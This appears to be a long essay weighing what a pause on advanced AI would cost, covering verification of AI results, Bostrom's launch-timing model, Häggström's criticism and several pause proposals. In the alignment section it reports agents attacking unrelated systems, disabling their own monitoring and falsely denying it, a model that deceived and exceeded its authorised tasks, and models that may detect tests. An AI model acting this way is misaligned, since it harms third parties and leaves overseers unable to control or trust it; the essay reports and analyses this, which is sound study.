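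Formal proofs also leave people something to check. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, points out that the proofs need no review, but a mistake in the definitions, the model of the machine or the checker can undermine all of them. Such mistakes are common. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, audited a set of 161 programming problems with formal statements of what a correct solution must do. They found 80 of the statements arguably wrong, though the people who built the set had accepted every one. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) warns of a simpler failure, in which a program is proved to meet a condition that every program meets.

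The best answer to Keles is that people can read the part they need to trust if it is short enough. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) describes how AI agents at Google DeepMind proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. The proofs run to about 6.5 million lines, which would take around nine working years to read at ten seconds a line. They depend on about 26,000 lines of definitions and statements, which would take about nine working days to read at the same rate. A team could read those lines and then reasonably use the proofs, even if it distrusted the agents that wrote them.

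Looking for such results can still be dangerous. To find a proof or an attack, people have to run a very capable system, usually with access to computers and many copies of itself. It can attack unrelated systems while it works, as agents did in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, and a correct answer would not have made up for those attacks. The answer can also be harmful because it is correct, as a practical attack on a widely used signature scheme would be.

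Plans and advice are the hardest to check. An AI might propose a way to rebuild a country's electricity grid over thirty years, or recommend how to train its successor. People can check parts of the grid plan, such as the cost of the cables, but they can't see how another plan would have turned out over the same thirty years. Even honest advice can be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. When Anthropic first asked Claude to improve on attacks against AES, Claude insisted that this was impossible and suggested working on another cipher. This advice was wrong, but the researchers would never have found that out if they had followed it.

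An AI with bad goals could give misleading advice on purpose, and the further its abilities exceeded ours, the harder it would be to catch. We would therefore get no benefit from plans like these unless the AI were aligned. Many of the grandest benefits that people expect from superintelligence, such as running an economy well, depend on such plans, so anyone who counts them as a loss from a pause has to assume that someone would have solved alignment.

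### Faults that tests do not find

Somebody could object that drugs and devices belong with the plans, because tests can miss hidden faults. Ordinary tests are good at finding accidental faults, but an AI that wanted to do harm could put a fault where nobody would look. Suppose a program misbehaves only when it receives one particular number out of 2⁶⁴. A tester who tried a billion random numbers a second for a year would have about one chance in 600 of finding it. Even a proof may not cover all the software a program depends on. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a program that Lean had verified, and a flaw in the software that Lean programs run on.

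This objection is strong for large software. People can partly answer it by demanding a proof, which covers every number, including the bad one. But a proof requires an exact statement of what the software should do, which people can write for a program that compresses files but probably not for one that manages a hospital.

The objection is much weaker for a drug. A small molecule acts the same way during a trial and afterwards, unlike software, which can behave well until a certain date. A trial would miss the drug's harm only if it were very rare or very slow to appear. Doctors already face both problems with human-designed drugs, and they watch for side effects after approval. To hide such harm on purpose, an AI would also need to predict the body's reactions better than the trial could measure them, which is far beyond what anyone has shown. Testing therefore protects people reasonably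 well against an untrustworthy designer of small, simple things, but this protection weakens as designs grow.

### How well aligned current models are

There was plenty of evidence in 2026 that developers could not yet rely on their models' goals. Amodei says that incidents similar to the OpenAI–Hugging Face one, but less severe, have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. He worries that within six to twelve months a comparable swarm could take over enough computers to do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

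By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). A few days later it described two more, in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that one of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the agents might only have been too persistent, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

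These nineteen cases show that agents sometimes misbehave, and that even the developer cannot always tell whether an agent had a bad goal or was trying too hard to finish a job. They are not enough to work out how often this happens. Nineteen would be very few among millions of tasks, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how many tasks there were or how many cases went unnoticed.

OpenAI also shelved a whole model. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. It reportedly deceived people more and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. So OpenAI had trained a frontier model that it could not make behave well enough to release.

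The tests revealed the problem and OpenAI acted on the results, which is encouraging, though a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. But a failed alignment test is more informative than a passed one. A model that deceives people during a test certainly has a problem, while good behaviour might mean that the model is aligned or that it recognised the test. Developers have no tool that can check a model's goals the way Lean checks a proof.

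## Bostrom's calculation of the cost of delay

Waiting might make superintelligence safer, since developers cannot yet rely on their models' goals, but people will die in the meantime. Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* weighs both effects in one calculation. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, of disease, ageing and other causes, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths. In reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he says that everyone also dies if nobody builds it. He therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette.

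The calculation counts only people alive now, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. An impersonal view also counts everyone who might be born later. Bostrom also leaves out what he calls arcane considerations, such as aliens, simulated worlds and the welfare of digital minds, so the calculation covers only how long people now alive will live and how good their lives will be. In a note above the online version, he warns that finding the best date all things considered would require taking other important factors into account.

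### Launch now or never

In his simplest model, Bostrom compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. Life expectancy at birth is about 73 years worldwide and the median age is a little over 30, so he assumes the average person would live another 40 years without superintelligence. He assumes they would live another 1,400 if a launch succeeds, and that everyone would die immediately if it fails.

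Call the probability of failure P. Launching then gives people (1 − P) × 1,400 more years on average, and never launching gives them 40. Launching is better if

(1 − P) × 1,400 > 40, or P < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

On this model, launching raises life expectancy even if it has a 95% chance of killing everyone, because a 5% chance of living 1,400 years gives an expected 70 years of life.

Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years assumes that AI could find medicines beyond human reach. In rich countries, between 0.05% and 0.08% of healthy people in their early twenties die each year. If 0.07% of people died each year at every age, they would live about 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400, more years on average. To keep death rates that low, doctors would have to stop or reverse ageing in everyone, and nobody has yet done this for a single person. Bostrom calls the figure conservative because superintelligence might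 also prevent accidents and infections. In November 2026 he was still giving estimates of 1,200 to 1,400 years. IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (2026) reports that he stressed these estimates were hypothetical and had no clinical evidence behind them.

Bostrom also considers a much more modest case, in which medicine improves but ageing continues, and people live 60 more years after a successful launch. The highest acceptable risk is then 1 − 40/60, or 33%. He multiplies the years by their quality, so a better life after launch raises the limit.

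| Average life after a successful launch | Same quality as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |

Someone who doubts that AI will produce superhuman medicine can therefore accept all of Bostrom's reasoning and still reject a 40% risk, unless life after launch would be much better than it is now.

### How long to wait

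A choice between launching now and never launching leaves out the most common reason for a pause, which is that safety work takes time. Bostrom's next model lets people choose the launch date. Let m0 be the share of people who die each year before launch, and m1 the share who die each year after a successful one. He uses 1/40, or 2.5%, for m0 and 1/1,400 for m1. Let P be the risk of catastrophe if the launch happened today, and suppose that safety work lowers that risk by a fraction k each year.

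Launching today gives each person (1 − P)/m1 more years on average. Suppose people consider putting it off a little longer. The effects, at a yearly rate, are:

1. A share m0 of people die before the launch, and each of them loses (1 − P)/m1 expected years. The cost is m0(1 − P)/m1.
2. The risk falls by kP, so everyone else gains kP/m1.
3. People also live through the waiting time itself, which adds 1.

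Waiting is worth it as long as the gains exceed the cost:

1 + kP/m1 > m0(1 − P)/m1.

Multiplying by m1 gives m1 + kP > m0 − m0P. Collecting the terms in P gives P > (m0 − m1)/(m0 + k). So the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

P* = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + k).

Bostrom derives the same result with calculus in his Appendix A. He writes the expected years of life as a function of the launch date t and finds where the slope is zero, which gives t* = (1/r) ln[p0(m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)]. Here p0 is the starting risk and r corresponds to k. The risk at time t is p0 times e^(−rt), and P* is the risk at t*. If safety work achieves nothing, k is zero and P* is 1 − m1/m0, or 97%, as in the simpler model.

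Now suppose the starting risk is 50% and k is 10%. With 1,400 years at stake, P* is 0.0243/0.125, or 19.4%, and the risk takes about 9.5 years to fall that far. (Bostrom's table gives 9.4 years because he counts the 10% as the drop over a full year, which makes r slightly more than 0.1.) In the model, 21% of people die during the wait. But the survivors face a 19% risk instead of 50%, so a typical person's chance of being alive after the launch rises from 50% to 64%.

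If a successful launch gives people only 60 more years, P* falls to 6.7% and the best wait is about 20 years. Launching at once would then be worse than never launching, giving people 30 years on average instead of 40, while waiting the 20 years would give them about 50. A longer wait makes sense here because somebody who dies during it misses 60 more years of life rather than 1,400. People who accept the rest of the model should therefore want a longer pause if they expect less from superhuman medicine.

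Bostrom's argument depends much less on how soon a cure for ageing arrives than on whether it ever does, so slow clinical trials make little difference. If the cure reaches patients ten years after the launch, and people die at today's rate until then, a successful launch is worth about 1,100 years of life instead of 1,400, and the best wait before launching grows by only about a month.

The best wait depends on safety progress in a less obvious way:

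| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(The online version gives 14.3 years in the top right-hand cell as well, but Bostrom's own formula gives 31.4.)

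A short wait is enough if safety work is very fast, but if it is very slow, waiting often achieves too little to be worth the deaths. The longest waits make sense when the speed is somewhere in between, or when the risk is so high that even slow progress is valuable. This makes k, the speed of safety work, as important as the risk itself, and nobody knows its value. Two people who agree that the risk is 50% should disagree completely about a pause if one expects safety work to remove 1% of the risk each year and the other expects 10%.

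### Discounting, better lives and fear of death

Many people care less about a year of life in the distant future than about next year. When Bostrom discounts future years at 3% a year, the value of a 1,400-year life shrinks to about 33 years and that of a 40-year life to about 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice as much as the shorter one, instead of 35 times as much. If safety work achieves nothing, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to about 44%. In the example with a 50% risk and 10% progress, the best delay rises from 9.4 to 11.3 years.

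The best wait is shorter if life after launch would be better than life now. In the example, it falls to 6.7 years if life would be twice as good, and to 4.1 years if it would be ten times as good. Even if life would be infinitely good, people would do best to wait about three and a half years, until the risk had fallen to 34%, because a failed launch would lose them that life too. When the difference in quality is large enough, discounting also favours an earlier launch instead of a later one, since impatient people want the better life sooner.

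Bostrom then accounts for risk aversion. Few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or kill them now, even though accepting and refusing give the same average lifespan. He uses estimates from health economics in which the value of a life grows as its length to the power 0.74. With discounting and a life twice as good, this raises the best wait from 6.7 to 8.4 years.

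That is probably still not cautious enough. Without discounting, a life 35 times as long would be about 14 times as valuable on this scale, so a person should accept a 90% chance of dying today for a 10% chance of living 1,400 years, which hardly anyone would do. Economists estimated the scale from choices about ordinary lifespans, and it probably doesn't hold for lifespans of centuries.

The economist Charles Jones found that a similar assumption matters even more in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his model, society decides how many years to use an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. If every doubling of income is equally valuable, society should use it for 40 years. That would make incomes about 55 times as high, with a one in three chance of killing everyone. If extra income loses its value somewhat faster, society should stop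 after four or five years, with about a 4% chance of killing everyone.

If AI also reduces death rates in Jones's model, society should accept far more risk, because rich people soon run out of things they badly want to buy but still want to live longer. So in both models the main reason to take large risks is better medicine, and the case for hurrying is much weaker for someone who expects AI to bring mostly wealth.

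### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

In the models so far, safety work either goes at a steady speed or doesn't happen. Bostrom thinks the work would speed up once a system capable of superintelligence existed, because researchers could study that system and even have it help them. He therefore separates the time until such a system is ready from any deliberate pause before it is widely used.

In Bostrom's main scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years of the pause and 25% a year for the next year. It then falls at 5% or 10% a year for five years, and at 2% a year after that. The first 1.3 years cut the risk almost in half, while the following five years, at the 5% rate, remove less than a quarter of what is left. If the system is ready now, the best pause at that 5% rate is 1.3 years for a starting risk of 50% and less than four months for a starting risk of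 5%.

Bostrom also asks what happens if people can speed up the first stage. Suppose the system is five years away by default, the starting risk is 20%, and safety work removes 10% of the risk a year until then. The best plan would be to build the system immediately, if possible, and then pause for 1.3 years. He sums up this policy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

Researchers can reasonably expect to learn more from a finished system than from guesses about it, but Bostrom chose the figures for the burst of progress, and his advice to hurry depends on them. He also assumes that the system causes no catastrophe until people launch it. The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident suggests that a finished system might do damage before launch. Bostrom accepts that the world could become more dangerous around this time, and finds that doubling the ordinary death rate shortens the best pause somewhat.

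In another version, people don't know the risk and have to learn it from tests. A system with a risk of 10% passes each test 90% of the time, and a system with a risk of 80% passes only 20% of the time. If nothing changed between tests, the first would have a 73% chance of passing three in a row, and the second would have less than a 1% chance. But a system with a risk of 20% would pass all three about half the time, so the tests are poor at telling fairly safe systems from moderately dangerous ones.

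Bostrom finds that people should follow a rule instead of fixing a date, launching sooner when tests go well and later when they go badly. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it brings the launch forward by two years but slightly raises the risk. However, Bostrom assumes better tests than developers have, since a real model might detect that it is being tested.

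### Pauses that go wrong

Bostrom does not conclude that governments should speed AI up, and he says that his models imply no particular policy. Nobody controls the date of superintelligence, and an attempt to change it may have other effects. He lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. For example:

- It comes too early, people decide it was pointless, and they refuse a later pause that would have helped.
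- It exempts national security, so the work moves to the military, with more secrecy and a greater emphasis on weapons.
- Chips and algorithms keep improving, so AI advances in one dangerous leap when the pause ends.
- Governments build a powerful system of surveillance to enforce it, and keep the system.

He also worries that a temporary pause could become permanent. He gives no probabilities for these risks, so they are more a reason to design a pause carefully than an estimate of the harm. He accepts that a failed campaign could do some good, such as attracting money for safety research.

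Bostrom finds a pause relatively attractive when the leading company uses up its own lead on extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new government powers, and it ends automatically when a rival catches up. But Bostrom estimates that any current lead is only a few months, while the best pause in his models is often 1.3 years, so a company pausing on its own would probably have to end its pause too soon.

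### Who takes the gamble

The best launch date varies widely from person to person. Somebody with eight years left to live has an m0 of about 1/8. In the simple timing model with 10% progress, their P* is 55%, so they should want to launch immediately even at a 50% risk. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that Bostrom expects after a successful launch. The 20-year-old therefore loses almost nothing by waiting another year, and the wait makes the launch safer.

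This also shows a weakness in the average. In the model, 2.5% of people die each year, but 62 million deaths are only about 0.75% of the world's population. People can have 40 years left on average and still die at a low rate now, since most of them will die when they are old. Bostrom's constant rate moves many of those deaths earlier, which makes waiting look worse than it is. At 0.75%, with a 50% starting risk and 10% progress, the best wait is about 21 years instead of nine and a half. The death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, but even at 1% the best wait is about 18 years.

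Bostrom also considers prioritarianism, the view that the worst off should get extra weight. He thinks this favours an earlier launch, because the old and the sick cannot wait for better odds, and people in poverty or misery have less to lose and more to gain. This assumes that the poor would receive the new medicine. Bostrom leaves open who would benefit most from a successful launch, but the answer matters to this argument, because a failed launch would kill the poor along with everyone else.

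Some people think that anyone who reaches about seventy has had a full life and gains little from extra years. On that view, the young have the strongest claim, and the launch should come much later. Bostrom thinks people believe this mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence could cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people want to live, but it doesn't show that they would risk their grandchildren's lives to live longer. Bostrom replies that people love their parents and grandparents too, so concern for relatives roughly cancels out.

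Another problem is that the 97% limit comes from an average, which is the same whether everyone faces a 97% chance of death or 97% of people certainly die and the rest live for 1,400 years. The second case averages 42 years per person now alive, slightly more than the 40 that people would have had without a launch, but few people would call it an improvement. Bostrom replies that the simple model shows only what happens to life expectancy, not which risks are acceptable, and that this is why he added caution and concern for the worst off. But his formal models measure caution about one's own life and give no extra weight to everybody dying together.

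### Longer lives without superintelligence

Bostrom's m0 could also change. If ordinary research or specialist models slowed ageing, m0 would fall and people could wait more safely. In the extreme case, other medicine would lower the death rate to m1 before the launch. The numerator of P* would then be zero, and in the simple timing model no remaining risk would be worth taking while safety work continued.

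Bostrom agrees that such a breakthrough could justify a much longer delay. His example is a treatment that cuts the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years. People could then put off the launch for 50 years and decline less than they would in a ten-year wait without the treatment. They would spend five years declining at the current rate and 45 years at a tenth of it, which is equivalent to about 9.5 years at the current rate.

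Discounting weakens this effect, since people also want a better life soon. If the system is ready now and the initial risk is 50%, lowering the death rate to its post-launch level lengthens the best pause only from 1.3 to 6.3 years. If the initial risk is 95%, the best pause lengthens from 6.3 to almost 25 years.

Bostrom thinks a breakthrough of this kind is more likely if superintelligence is decades away, and he doesn't expect AI just short of superintelligence to lower death rates quickly. That is plausible for the next few years. But supporters of a pause can use the same model to argue for funding medical research and specialist models during a pause on more general AI, since this would save lives directly and reduce what is lost by waiting.

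### People who do not exist yet

Bostrom is famous for arguing that future people matter enormously. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), he concluded that safety matters far more than speed, even though every delay in settling the galaxy loses a vast number of possible lives. Galaxies last for billions of years, so reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. In the 2026 model, the same reduction is worth a delay of about six months when the risk is around 20%.

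The timing formula can be adapted to the impersonal view. Let m0 be the yearly chance that something other than AI destroys humanity, and suppose that a successful launch ends this danger. If m0 is 0.1% and safety work removes 10% of the AI risk each year, P* is about 1%. If the AI risk starts at 50%, the wait would be 39 years. That is much longer than nine and a half years, but far shorter than ten million because safety work eventually has little risk left to remove.

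The new paper mostly puts numbers on a point from Bostrom's 2014 book, so this contrast doesn't mean that he has changed his mind. *Superintelligence 27*, a summary of part of the book, states that the person-affecting view favours speed because present people could die before superintelligence arrives. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) had already discussed whether to speed up or slow down its development.

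One reader of the online version objected that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have gambled everything on slim hopes of immortality and probably gone extinct. This is a good objection. Under the simplest model, any generation offered a gamble with a 4% chance of 1,400-year lives and a 96% chance of extinction should have taken it, and people alive today would probably never have been born.

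Bostrom replies that he does not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more complicated ethics, and that it helps to study one part at a time. He adds that voters and governments usually care about an even narrower group, since they give little weight to foreigners, let alone to people who may live thousands of years from now. Those priorities make his calculation relevant to predicting what people will want, but they are a weak reason to leave future people out when deciding what to do.

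### Häggström's criticism

The paper dismayed the mathematician Olle Häggström, who credits Bostrom with a large influence on his views. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström (2026) calls the restriction to people now alive a "deniability clause". He argues that readers will take away a case for hurrying, and that if anyone calls it reckless, Bostrom can answer that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Häggström calls this a motte-and-bailey tactic, after a castle whose owner enjoys the open land but retreats to the tower when attacked.

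Bostrom has admitted that people may well quote the paper this way, and says he is not good at keeping his writing on message. In late November, wolajacy used nearly the same line to argue against a pause, saying that everyone dies if no one builds superintelligence. Bostrom clearly stated the paper's limits in its title and conclusion, so the charge of bad faith seems unfair. But Häggström is right that choosing which calculation to publish first also affects the debate, and Bostrom says he may never do the impersonal calculation.

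Häggström also thinks the model misdescribes what people want. He expects that if you asked the average person what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, they would think you were on drugs. People want their children to be happy and the world to continue, and a count of their own healthy years leaves out most of that. A model could include such wishes, but someone would first have to find out how strong they are.

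Häggström's best point is about consent. In Bostrom's comparison, a patient decides whether to have surgery, but with superintelligence a company or a government would make that choice for everyone, including people who had refused. Häggström accepts that requiring every person's agreement would amount to a ban, and asks instead for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent. When a reader raised a similar complaint, Bostrom replied that one can analyse the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it, and that the people who decide will probably not be those with the best right to decide.

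That reply is a defense of the analysis, not an argument for a launch. Old and young people can have opposite interests in the launch date, and an average cannot determine whose interests should take priority. Häggström would not use a formula to choose the date. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down is not enough and the driver has to stop.

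## What four kinds of pause would stop

How much a pause would give up depends on which AI it covers. Some proposals would have prevented the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, while others would barely have delayed it. People also cite the proof as a reason to stop. Two days after Levent Alpöge announced it, Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's superintelligence laboratory, called it the clearest sign of what is coming. Faisal (2026) reports in *Meta's AI Chief Says Superintelligence Is Arriving* that within hours, lawmakers in Washington were quoting Wang to push for a ban.

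### The terms of each proposal

The Future of Life Institute published its open letter in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months", a request Bernie Sanders's Senate office quotes in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. The pause would have covered only the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, so everyone could have kept using GPT-4 itself. If the laboratories refused, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. The laboratories were meant to spend the six months writing shared safety rules with outside experts, but none of them paused.

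Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for far too little. The introductory article *Would a slowdown in AI capabilities development decrease existential risk?* mentions him among those who wanted a stricter and longer halt. In *Time* that same month, he proposed an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He would shut down the large clusters of AI chips, cap the computing power anyone may use for training, and lower the cap as algorithms improve. Countries would have to be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the rules. He might exempt AI trained only on problems in biology and never to the point where it can talk or plan, but he would drop the exemption if it complicated the law.

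In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also suggest that nobody should have more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring, and that publishing research on more efficient AI should be illegal. Supporters of one draft treaty of this kind accept that it would give up useful AI and the American lead, and that it carries some risk of authoritarian rule. But they think the current race carries more of that risk, and that racing to build superintelligence is worse overall.

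The Statement on Superintelligence, published by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, has much milder terms. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. They do not ask for limits on chips or on research in general. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) wants governments to impose such a ban now instead of waiting for "another warning shot".

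A literal ban on superintelligence would have stopped none of the discoveries so far, because nobody has built a superintelligence. But a law that works has to stop developers before they finish one, so it can also cover less capable AI. For example, a US bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a federal regulator has written safety rules, according to Sanders's Senate office in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include any AI that matches humans across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so, which is a much lower threshold than far exceeding the best humans at nearly everything.

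The bill would also ban any system with even one of six "precursor" traits, such as the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors said in September that today's models can already automate research to build smarter AI. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) concludes that, by the sponsors' own account, the bill would outlaw models people already use. That seems right, and the ban would presumably cover the models behind the Riemann proof and the attack on HAWK.

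In a similar campaign in Britain, more than 70 MPs and members of the House of Lords asked Andy Burnham to back a superintelligence ban proposed by Alex Sobel, but the government answered that this was not the right approach, according to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026).

Dario Amodei's plan of September 2026 is pacing rather than a pause, since it lets training continue. Amodei proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

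1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished models. Banks already work with resident supervisors in this way. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for its rivals.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance unchecked. Some of this would be legally difficult, so they would need help from governments.
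3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei's outline sets no cap on capability or computing power and no date by which anything must stop. Its effect depends almost entirely on the limits companies would agree on in the second step.

The narrowest proposal, which an AI researcher published in September 2026, would halt only work that leads towards recursive self-improvement. It would pause training models to do AI research or design AI hardware, working on the remaining obstacles to general AI, and giving models long tasks that teach them the strategic skills they would need to take control. Mathematicians could still use AI to prove theorems and biologists could use it to study proteins, and companies could train new models for both. Casar now wants something similar. According to Reason, he told an interviewer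 in November that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement might even attract Republicans.

### Four discoveries under each set of rules

The table shows how each proposal might have affected the Riemann proof, the enzyme system that Claude noticed in viral DNA, the attack on the HAWK signature scheme, and a new specialist model that predicts protein shapes. The entries are inferences, since nobody can rerun the last few years under different rules. "Prevented" means the result would probably still be years away. The last three rows cover the case where the rules took effect on 1 January 2026.

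| Proposal | Riemann proof | Enzyme system | HAWK attack | Specialist protein model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 letter as written | Delayed by six months at most | Delayed by six months at most | Delayed by six months at most | Untouched |
| 2023 letter, with its cap kept until now | Prevented | Delayed until the Copenhagen team published | Delayed by weeks or months | Untouched |
| Global ban on advanced AI | Prevented | Delayed until the Copenhagen team published | Delayed by weeks or months | Untouched if small; a large one would need permission |
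| Amodei's pacing plan | Delayed, perhaps by a year or two | Delayed until the Copenhagen team published, at most | Delayed by weeks or months, at most | Untouched |
| Pause on self-improvement only | Delayed by about seven months, perhaps more | Delayed until the Copenhagen team published, at most | Delayed by weeks or months, at most | Untouched, perhaps sooner |

The six-month pause the letter asked for would have changed very little. It would have ended in September 2023. All three discoveries came from Anthropic's models, and Anthropic released nothing that clearly matched GPT-4 until March 2024, so the pause might not have delayed the company at all.

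Keeping the cap would have mattered a great deal for mathematics. OpenAI reported in 2024 that GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, solved about 12% of the problems in a contest for American school students. A model like that would not have proved the Riemann hypothesis, and nobody had proved it without AI. The cap would have mattered far less for the other two results, because the Copenhagen team already knew of the enzyme's repeats and two human cryptographers were close to the attack on HAWK. Nobody was using HAWK yet, so finding the attack a few months later would have done no harm.

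The entries for a global ban are similar but less certain, because the models of late 2025 were much better than GPT-4. Mathematicians might have achieved a good deal with those models if the ban had left them running. Yudkowsky's 2023 version of the ban would not have left them running, since it shuts down the large clusters that run such models.

There is a little evidence of what pacing would stop. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators. This did not stop the Riemann proof, which followed in November, though Anthropic may have trained the model before making the promise. Limits on the speed of progress would have had more effect. The table's figure comes from Amodei's hope that slowing down could add a year or two before models reach critical levels of capability.

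The seven months in the last row come from a rough calculation. The evaluation group METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. The calculation assumes the faster rate applied all year. Without AI's help, Anthropic would have advanced at 1.2 times the old rate instead of 2 times. The progress it made in the 10.6 months before the proof would have taken nearly 18 months, so the proof would have come in June 2027. The delay could have been longer, because Claude worked on the proof for weeks and the proposal restricts some of the training that prepares models for long tasks.

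A new protein model could be small enough to be allowed under nearly all of these rules. AlphaFold 2, the specialist model from Google DeepMind that made protein shapes predictable, took about 3 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train. Eight of the best chips of 2024 could do that in under two weeks. But ESM3, a larger protein model from 2024, took about 10²⁴ operations, which would take the same eight chips ten years. Yudkowsky and Soares's rules would require anyone building another ESM3 to use a monitored data centre.

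### Could specialist models do the work instead?

Many supporters of a pause say we would not have to give up the medicines, because specialist models can find them. In *Stop!*, a plea to AI developers, Ralston (2026) accepts that advanced AI can save lives but thinks it can do so without recursive self-improvement or general superintelligence.

AlphaFold is the best evidence for this. Experimenters had worked out the shapes of roughly 200,000 proteins in half a century, and by 2022 AlphaFold had predicted more than 200 million. AlphaFold can't hold a conversation or plan an attack on a computer network. The machine-designed chips and detectors also came from specialist programs.

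The September proposal for a narrow pause estimates that a model trained only on biology, with as much computing power and data as a current frontier model, would be 10 to 100 times as capable at biology as that frontier model. The reasoning is that skill in one field transfers only weakly to others, so most of a general model's training goes to things a biologist doesn't need.

Nobody has run this experiment, and it isn't clear what being ten times as capable at biology would mean. The nearest comparison is protein design, where the specialist RFdiffusion had less than twice the success rate of GPT-6.2, on a different set of targets. But RFdiffusion dates from 2023 and was trained with a tiny fraction of the computing power used for GPT-6.2, so specialisation clearly saves a lot of computing power. This doesn't show that a specialist a thousand times larger would be much better. AlphaFold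 learned from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured over decades. No similar collection exists for questions such as which drugs will fail in people, and buying more chips would not create one.

In mathematics, the evidence mostly favours general-purpose models. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, a specialised system that worked in Lean, reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with help from a geometry program. It needed up to three days for some problems, and people had to translate the problems into Lean first. A year later, general-purpose models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard working in ordinary language and within the contest's time limits. The Riemann proof then came from a general-purpose model that could draw on most of the number theory of the last fifty years.

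A specialist might still have found it. In 2023 Google DeepMind's FunSearch, which combined a fairly weak language model with a search program, found a larger solution to a problem about sets of points than anyone had known. Somebody could also train a large language model only on mathematics. But a model that reads the literature, tries hundreds of ideas, writes millions of lines of code and directs copies of itself has most of the skills AI research requires. I expect regulators would have great trouble deciding whether to call it a specialist.

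Some mathematical discoveries also speed up AI directly. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a new way to multiply certain small matrices. The same system made one step of training Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut their total training time by about 1%. A rule that protects mathematics and forbids AI research would have to either allow or forbid AlphaEvolve.

Narrow limits are harder to enforce than broad ones. Inspectors can count chips, and satellites can spot large data centres, but to enforce a pause on self-improvement alone, inspectors would have to know which data and practice tasks went into every large training run. A company could argue that practice in AI research also helps a model with biology, and end up with a model that can improve itself. The proposal's author admits this, but points out that companies would have less reason to cheat under a narrow pause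 because they would still have a profitable business.

What a pause would stop also depends a lot on whether the law restricts what a model can do or what people do with it. The Sanders–Casar bill bans possessing models that can automate AI research, so it would remove the general-purpose models that mathematicians use now. A law against using such models for AI research would leave them available to mathematicians, but officials would have to monitor how the laboratories use their own computers.

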